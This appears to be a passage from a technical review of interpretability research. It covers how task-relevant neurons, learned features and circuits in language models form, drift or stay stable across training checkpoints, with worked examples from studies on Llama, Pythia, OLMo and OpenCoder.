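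The researchers also tested whether the selected neurons stand out from the rest. They ranked all 352,256 hidden units of Llama 2 7B by how reliably each indicates the correct answer, divided them into sets of 64, and built a probe from each set. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the probes built from the lowest-ranked sets did better than guessing. The top neurons are therefore the upper end of a continuous range, and which ones count as "skill neurons" depends on the chosen cut-off.

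The probes also depended on the tokens the model had to write as its answer. On paraphrase detection, neurons selected with one set of instructions and examples worked almost as well with another, but much less well when the answer tokens changed. This fits the suspicion that many neurons that score high on multiple-choice tests track the answer symbol.

### More features than neurons

Even a good intervention on single neurons may miss how the model stores information. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is about law" or "the answer is B". The superposition hypothesis says that networks store features as overlapping directions. Overlap lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, with each neuron helping to represent several.

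Take three features and two neurons. When exactly one feature is active, the neurons have these activations:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect law, a later neuron can use input weights of 1 and 0. It gets 1 when law is active and −0.5 when medicine or sport is active instead, and a ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Similar weights detect the other two features, so later neurons can read all three features from only two neurons. This works if the features rarely occur together. If medicine and sport are both active, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and the detector for medicine gets 0.5 instead of 1.

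Zeroing neuron 1 would remove the law feature completely, but it would also lower the medicine and sport detectors' readings from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who tested only law questions might call neuron 1 a law neuron. This is one reason to measure other tasks after an ablation, and it may help explain why sparing shared neurons reduces the damage to other tasks.

The same kind of spreading can make single-neuron scores almost useless. Suppose the activations of 4,096 neurons are uncorrelated with one another, and a linear probe that combines them identifies the correct letter on every four-option question. The neurons' squared probing scores then add up to 3, because a choice among four letters amounts to three independent contrasts and each contributes 1. If the information is spread evenly, each neuron's score is

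$$r=\sqrt{\frac{3}{4096}}\approx0.027$$

A layer as a whole could reveal the answer perfectly even if the information were spread across so many neurons that no single neuron's score stood out from chance. On MMLU, chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.019. At the other extreme, a few neurons with scores near 1 could carry all the information. Durrani and colleagues found that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while information about interjections was concentrated in a few.

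### Following learned features across checkpoints

If features are directions, researchers can try to learn and examine those directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce lists of features that are hard to match. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints together.

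Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM). If $x_c$ is the activation vector at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes one set of feature activations $f$ and uses it to reconstruct every checkpoint's vector:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c+b\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^{c}_{\text{dec}}f+b_c$$

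Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises active features. A feature that matters at only one checkpoint will have large output weights for that checkpoint and small ones for the others.

To measure when a feature matters for a task, Bayazit and colleagues estimated its indirect effect, meaning how much worse the model would distinguish a correct word from an incorrect one with the feature set to zero. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

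$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08, its shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

The tasks test subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have". Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level, but the features it relied on kept changing considerably even after accuracy levelled off. At 1 billion tokens, important features included one for word endings such as the "-ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that denote people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion, while one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features responded to one language, while later ones more often responded to several.

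The effects are gradient-based estimates, which the researchers checked by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. The ratio of a feature's measured effects at two checkpoints agreed closely with its RelIE, with rank correlations mostly above 0.9. A measure based only on the size of a feature's output weights agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.32 in one comparison.

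RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to be shared. Effects may also grow at later checkpoints simply because the model becomes more confident, without any change in the features' roles. The crosscoders also reconstruct late checkpoints less well, so their features leave out some of what the later model uses. In a comparison of three Pythia checkpoints, running the model on reconstructed activations raised its text-prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and 0.54 at 286 billion.

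Bayazit and colleagues cite the phase transitions reported by Nakagi and colleagues as one precedent for their choice of checkpoints, but they don't study MMLU or the other benchmarks. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of models this size took them about 12 hours on one processor, and they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters.

### The case for neurons

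Neurons already exist in every checkpoint, so researchers can study them without extra training or reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B can be explained without using too many neurons, contrary to the usual objection to neuron-level explanations.

They looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the output scores of two verb forms, such as "is" and "are". Then they kept the top neurons and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. If $m$ is the difference in output scores, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

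$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that averages replace all the neurons. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse and averaged only the circuit's neurons, to check that the behaviour disappears.

Both tests gave nearly perfect results with about 200 neurons. The model has about 459,000 hidden units, and the 200 may include some of them more than once, because Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two token positions as two neurons. Circuits of hidden units were as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, partly because of a better estimate of each neuron's effect. This estimate replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients.

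The choice of unit mattered more. With the same estimation method, circuits made of block outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden units. If Nakagi and colleagues scored block outputs, they probably used the unit less suited to locating a computation.

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, in which the model has to find the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer. These questions are much closer to benchmark questions than verb agreement is, although each still involves a single, well-defined chain of facts.

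Small circuits don't rule out superposition. The agreement sentences follow a few templates, so most of the other features a neuron helps represent may be inactive or constant in all of them. Replacing activations with averages preserves whatever is constant. The same neuron could have a different role in a question about law. MMLU questions vary far more, and the circuit for answering them may be much larger or differ by subject.

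Researchers could apply this method to OLMo-2's existing checkpoints, using pairs of MMLU questions with reordered options. At each checkpoint, they could compare the neurons that affect the choice of letter with those with the highest probing scores.

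## Whether the same neurons keep the information

The rising scores in OLMo-2's later layers don't show whether the same neurons score high at every checkpoint. Suppose 200 of a layer's 4,096 neurons score 0.3 at one checkpoint and 400 do at a later one. The layer's average and distribution of scores would be the same whether the 400 included all of the earlier 200 or none of them.

Information can therefore stay in a layer after it first appears, even as different neurons come to carry it. A new classifier trained on the whole layer at each checkpoint would succeed every time, but one trained at a single checkpoint and applied unchanged to a much later one would fail, because it would rely on neurons that no longer carry the information.

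In an animal's brain, the neurons that carry a piece of information can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) looked for it in the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code.

### How Wilam identified the neurons

Wilam studied 169 constructs of the programming language Python, such as the keyword "for", which starts a loop, and the function "len", which returns a length. In one set of prompts the construct has its grammatical role. In the other, the same word appears outside that role, for example in a comment or a piece of quoted text. A neuron's response to the construct is the difference between its average activations on the two sets:

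$$p_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{role}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{other}},\qquad z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation at that kind of position in ordinary code. If a neuron's activation is 2.5 standard deviations above its mean when "for" starts a loop and 0.5 above it when "for" is in a comment, its response is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

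The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest responses, or 7,373 of the model's 147,456. They must be hidden units, because Wilam read them before the block's output matrix.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes in detail how a program generated the prompts. The program drew variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs at the rates Wilam measured in 253,398 public Python files. Wilam ran it twice, keeping the same eight basic forms of each construct but changing the surrounding code. At a single trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two runs shared about 84% of their neurons. About 16% of a set therefore seems to change even when the model doesn't, and Wilam subtracts this share from every comparison between checkpoints. If 46% of a construct's carriers are no longer in the set at a later checkpoint, the change beyond noise is 30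 percentage points.

### Stable behaviour and changing carriers

The main series has 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2,034 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, stayed constant throughout.

Wilam measured the model's loss on 16 constructs whose grammar determines or restricts the next token. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". The measurements form 24 series. During the first 84 billion tokens (4% of training), the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. After that, it stayed flat in 20 and rose in four. Where only one token is allowed, the loss is about 0.09 nats, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 91%.

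Wilam then removed carrier sets from the running model and compared the loss with the loss after removing random sets of the same size.

| Carriers measured at | Removed at | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs where the set did more harm than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 8 of 16 |
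| 2,034 billion | 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 8 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 2,034 billion | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 4 of 14 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats means that removing the carriers leaves the right token's probability about a third lower than removing a random set does. Wilam concludes that the model relies more and more on its current carriers until the end of training. The evidence for this increase is stronger up to 84 billion tokens than afterwards. From then on, the median rises, but the intervals overlap almost completely and the number of constructs in the last column stays at eight.

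The set of neurons carrying each construct kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart (about 84 to 126 billion tokens), the change beyond noise fell from 40 percentage points early in this stretch of training to 30 near the end. Including noise, nearly half of a typical construct's carriers still dropped out over that interval late in training. Even so, a linear classifier identified the constructs from the activations with at least 99.8% accuracy at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam tried it.

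The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and about a third of the neurons that left a set were still in the top 10%. But the sets changed similarly when Wilam used only the top 1%, and the responses of all neurons, compared without a cut-off, also kept changing.

The sets from 84 billion tokens had largely lost their importance by the end. Only 14% of their neurons were still carriers, and Wilam could not distinguish their median effect from that of random sets. However, four of the 14 sets did more harm than any of the 320 random sets. For each set, the probability of this happening by chance is only about 1 in 321. Some old sets evidently kept part of their function, perhaps through the neurons that were still carriers.

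### Neurons that return

Many neurons that leave a set later return. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron returned to the same construct's set at a later checkpoint. Among comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same time, 17% were in it later. The median absence was 10,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens.

Over 92% of the departures were larger than the difference between the two prompt runs, so noise near the cut-off can't explain most of them. However, the comparison with the matched neurons is generous, because those neurons only had to be outside the set and many may never have responded to the construct. A recent carrier is likely to be closer to the cut-off than they are. The difference between 57% and 17% therefore shows that neurons keep a tendency to respond to a construct, but not that anything pulls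 them back.

The full sets of neurons did not recur. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. If the model had been switching among a few fixed sets, some would have most resembled much earlier ones. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, with different neurons from the pool carrying it at different times.

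### Whether the method could have detected settling

Before looking at the data, Wilam predicted that the carriers of most constructs would stop changing at some point in the two trillion tokens. A construct counted as settled if the share of its carriers that were still carriers at a later checkpoint rose above a threshold and stayed there.

With this rule, 12 constructs seemed to settle at 1,527 billion tokens because of how the checkpoints were spaced. Near the end of training, the only later checkpoints to compare with are close by, and carrier sets always look more stable over short intervals. Wilam therefore changed the rule to require that two ways of choosing the later checkpoint agree and that the share stay high for at least two more checkpoints. No construct met the new conditions.

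A strict rule can miss real settling. To check this, Wilam altered the measured series so that the carriers stopped changing at a known point in training, either abruptly or gradually, and added noise from other constructs. The rule detected at least 99% of the abrupt cases at each of five points from 84 billion to 1,500 billion tokens. It also detected at least 99% of the gradual cases that began by 500 billion tokens, but none that began at 1,000 or 1,500 billion. It found no settling in 338 unaltered series.

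Abrupt settling is therefore unlikely anywhere in that range, but some constructs may have begun to settle slowly after 500 billion tokens. The change kept slowing, which is compatible with this. "Never settles" is accurate for the two trillion tokens Wilam examined, but a longer run might give a different result.

### Possible causes of drift

Other researchers have shown mathematically that after a two-layer network learns a function, random variation between training batches keeps moving its weights in directions that don't affect the loss. The theory predicts that this drift is slower for inputs the network sees often. Wilam found instead that the set of neurons carrying a construct changed as fast for common constructs as for rare ones.

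In the one layer Wilam examined, the weights also moved less than random steps would have moved them. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 25,000 independent steps would move a weight about $0.0003\times\sqrt{25{,}000}\approx0.047$. The weights actually moved about 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training, so successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out.

Wilam thinks it most likely that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training noise moves the model among them. This explains why neurons return and why old sets lose importance, but not why the movement becomes more confined. Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. In a separate branch of OpenCoder's training, the learning rate fell and change slowed for all 169 constructs, but the training data changed at the same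 time.

These results come from a single-author preprint on one training run of one code model. The constructs are elements of grammar, far simpler than MMLU questions, and the results on loss and removal cover only 16 of them. At the first checkpoint, nearly all constructs already had a concentrated set of carriers, so Wilam could not observe how the sets formed.

### A grammar circuit that shrinks

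In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found much more continuity. They followed subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", through one training run of Pythia 1B and ten of Pythia 410M. They ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated effect on the verb, using a method similar to Arora and colleagues', and then tested those neurons in the running model.

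Let $G$ be the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log-probability, and $G'$ its value on the same sentence with the other form of the subject ("key" instead of "keys"). Replacing neurons' activations with their averages changes the preference to $G_{\text{avg}}$, and replacing them with their activations on the other sentence changes it to $G_{\text{swap}}$. The two test scores are

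$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{avg}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G'}$$

For example, 18 neurons and one attention head were selected in the finished Pythia 1B, where $G=3.48$ and $G'=-3.48$. One intervention changed the preference to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. The other changed it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated the smallest number of top-ranked subject neurons that scored at least 50% on both tests. In Pythia 1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end of training, even though accuracy was already 99% at step 2,000 and ended at 95%. The table shows how many neurons each set shared with the next. All the percentages are based on the published counts, but only the percentages of the smaller set follow the researchers' own comparison.

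| Steps compared | Sizes of the two sets | Neurons in both | Share of smaller set | Share of earlier set kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 5,000 | 555 and 83 | 70 | 84% | 13% |
| 5,000 and 8,000 | 83 and 42 | 40 | 95% | 48% |
| 8,000 and 18,000 | 42 and 21 | 21 | 100% | 50% |
| 18,000 and 50,000 | 21 and 41 | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| 50,000 and 143,000 | 41 and 31 | 29 | 94% | 71% |

Between the first two checkpoints, the model came to depend on far fewer neurons, and nearly all of those that remained had been important before. The neurons therefore look very stable when measured against the smaller, later set, but Wilam's measure, the share of the earlier set that has left, is 87%.

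Two of the ten smaller runs were exceptions. Their loss jumped during training, and afterward they relied on almost entirely new neurons. One run kept none of the 12 neurons it had used before the jump, and the other kept only one of 35. A disturbance in training can therefore move a skill to different neurons within a single run.

Attention changed more than the neurons did. In all 11 runs, the set of three attention heads with the largest effect changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. In Pythia 1B, one head in the third-to-last layer gradually replaced two in the last layer, and many neurons that had worked with one of the old heads came to work with the new one. So a neuron can stay important for a task even when the attention heads it works with change.

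### Neurons that contribute to facts

*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on 906 simple associations, such as a country and its capital. OLMo-7B is an ordinary model, a predecessor of the models Nakagi and colleagues studied. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each have 64 small feed-forward blocks but use only eight for each token.

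The researchers scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the right word:

$$I(v)=\log p(w\mid x+v)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $v$ the neuron's contribution and $w$ the right word. If the contribution raises the probability of $w$ from 20% to 22%, the score is about 0.095. They then compared the top 1% of feed-forward neurons at successive checkpoints, ignoring the sign of the score.

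In OLMo-7B, the Jaccard overlap peaked at 10.2% after 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. For lists of equal length, this means they shared about 19% of their neurons at the peak and 9% at step 600,000, whereas random lists would share 1%. In OLMoE, the overlap reached 44.2% by the end, so the lists shared about 61% of their neurons.

Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that a mixture of experts develops a stable core. But the models also differ in size, data and length of training, and part of OLMoE's overlap may come from how it chooses experts. If it uses the same eight experts for the same prompts at two checkpoints, the top neurons at both must come from the same small part of the layer.

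Removing the top 1% of feed-forward neurons made OLMo-7B rank the right word among its top ten predictions 96% less often, so the neurons on the current list matter. But the researchers did not remove random neurons for comparison or test lists from earlier checkpoints, so they can't tell whether the neurons that left the list had lost their function.

### Evidence for stability

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that have close counterparts in other training runs. They recorded activations on five million tokens in five GPT-2 Small models trained from different starting weights. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation after they randomly mixed that model's neurons.

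About 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in layers 10 and 11 more than 90% were. If universal neurons were picked at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would be universal again. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than removing all the others did.

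This is good evidence that some neurons have lasting roles, but a neuron can stay universal while its role changes. It could respond to dates at one checkpoint and to names at the next, and count as universal at both if other models have neurons for dates and names. Correlating each neuron's activations across the two checkpoints would test for this. The result also covers only about 6% of neurons, and these are probably unusually stable, since several independent runs developed them.

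*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced how OLMo-7B recalls 160 facts at 40 checkpoints, from 20 to 838 billion training tokens, and in the finished model. It classified each attention head and feed-forward block as general or as specialised in certain kinds of token, relation or fact. General heads kept their role until the next checkpoint in 95% of cases, but heads specialised in particular facts did so in only 48%. Most feed-forward blocks stayed general.

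Each of these 32 blocks contains thousands of neurons, so a block can remain important for nearly every token while the neurons inside it change roles. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this, but could not extend the analysis to single neurons because it would have taken too much computation. They also used a much higher threshold for feed-forward blocks than for heads, which may make the blocks look more general. Their result is compatible with the high turnover that Wang and colleagues found among neurons in another version of the same model.

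### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers followed and how often they looked.

| Researchers | Units followed | Steps between checkpoints | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Top 5% of neurons by response | 1,000 to 91,000 | Sets keep changing |
| Yao and colleagues | 6 to 766 neurons by effect on the verb | 3,000 to 93,000 | Later sets mostly come from earlier ones |
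| Wang and colleagues | Top 1% of neurons by contribution | Up to about 100,000 | High turnover in the ordinary model |
| Nandan and colleagues | About 5% of neurons, with counterparts in other runs | 100,000 | Most keep their status |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Whole blocks and attention heads | Mostly 5,000 | Blocks more stable than heads |

Uneven spacing between checkpoints can by itself make change seem to speed up when it is slowing down. In OpenCoder, carrier sets kept 66% of their neurons between 67 and 71 billion tokens but only 49% between 1,500 and 1,900 billion, a much longer interval. At every fixed distance between checkpoints, change slowed down. Spacing may also explain the falling overlap in OLMo-7B, because Wang and colleagues' later checkpoints are further apart than their early ones.

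Noise makes lists of top neurons look less stable than they are, since neurons near the cut-off trade places. But a broad category such as "general block" hides small changes, which makes neurons look more stable. Of the five studies, only Wilam's repeats the measurement at the same checkpoint with new prompts and so shows how much of the turnover is noise.

The way researchers select neurons probably matters most. Thousands of neurons may respond to a construct while the model depends on only a few dozen, and those few could be stable even if most of the others are replaced. This would reconcile Wilam with Yao and colleagues, but it doesn't fit the removal experiment well. If OpenCoder depended on a small stable core, the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens should have included it, and removing them at the end of training should have done about as much harm as removing the neurons selected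 then. The harm was 0.28 nats smaller at the median. Either the two models differ, or OpenCoder's core formed after 84 billion tokens.

To decide between these explanations, researchers could rank OpenCoder's neurons by their effect on the next token at each checkpoint and check whether the top 30 stay the same. Other results also suggest that larger units are more stable than single neurons. Zhang and colleagues found that expert groups settled into stable roles much earlier than their members did. In Pythia 410M, Li and Li saw neurons join and leave the shared lists even as the total overlap grew.

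### Task neurons in a finished model

Researchers who pick high-scoring neurons in a finished model and trace them back through training can misjudge when the model learned a skill. In OpenCoder, only about 14% of the neurons that carried information about a construct at the end of training had also carried it at 84 billion tokens. Tracing the other 86% back would suggest that the model learned the construct later, although its loss on the construct had already reached its lowest level. Researchers avoid this error by selecting neurons again at every checkpoint.

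Drift also limits how long a list of task neurons remains useful. If developers train a model further, a monitor or an edit that targets particular neurons may stop working even though the model answers as before. The list is still correct for the checkpoint it came from. Drift affects a layer's average score less, because the average doesn't depend on which neurons score high.

### Following neurons through the OLMo-2 scores

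Nakagi and colleagues calculated a score for every neuron in the layers they examined, so they could look for drift without running the model again. They could correlate the neurons' MMLU scores between each pair of checkpoints and count how many of the top-scoring neurons are the same at both.

Measuring how much the set of top-scoring neurons changes between checkpoints requires an estimate of noise. Suppose the neurons' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.019. Scores from two separate sets of test questions at the same checkpoint would then correlate at about 0.87. If the scores followed a bell curve, the two lists of the top 1% would share only about half their neurons. Without this baseline, someone comparing lists from different checkpoints could report 50% turnover in a model that had not changed. Splitting the held-out questions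 in half would provide the baseline, although the scores from each half would be noisier.

The checkpoints being compared would also have to be evenly spaced. OLMo-2's checkpoints become sparse after 302 billion tokens, just when the scores begin to rise. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would therefore show a jump in turnover there even if the neurons changed at a constant rate. Comparing checkpoints about 300 billion tokens apart throughout the series would avoid this.

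If the neurons with the highest scores at 629 billion tokens still ranked highest at 3,896 billion, the late rise in scores would mean that particular neurons acquired a role and kept it. If the list kept changing by more than noise would explain, the layer as a whole would carry the information about the correct option, but the neurons carrying it would change. One list could also contain the other, as in the agreement circuit. To show that neurons kept the same role, the regression weights would also have to agree between checkpoints, since a neuron that responds to "A" at one checkpoint and to "C" at another can have the same high score at both.

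Changes in neurons' scores over time could also improve the evidence on whether MMLU and ARC share neurons. If both benchmarks depend on the same neurons for the same reason, a neuron's scores on the two should usually rise and fall together between checkpoints. Correlating these changes would exclude any lasting differences between neurons that contribute to the correlation of 0.864. It still could not separate shared knowledge from shared answer letters, so the researchers would have to repeat the analysis with different answer symbols.
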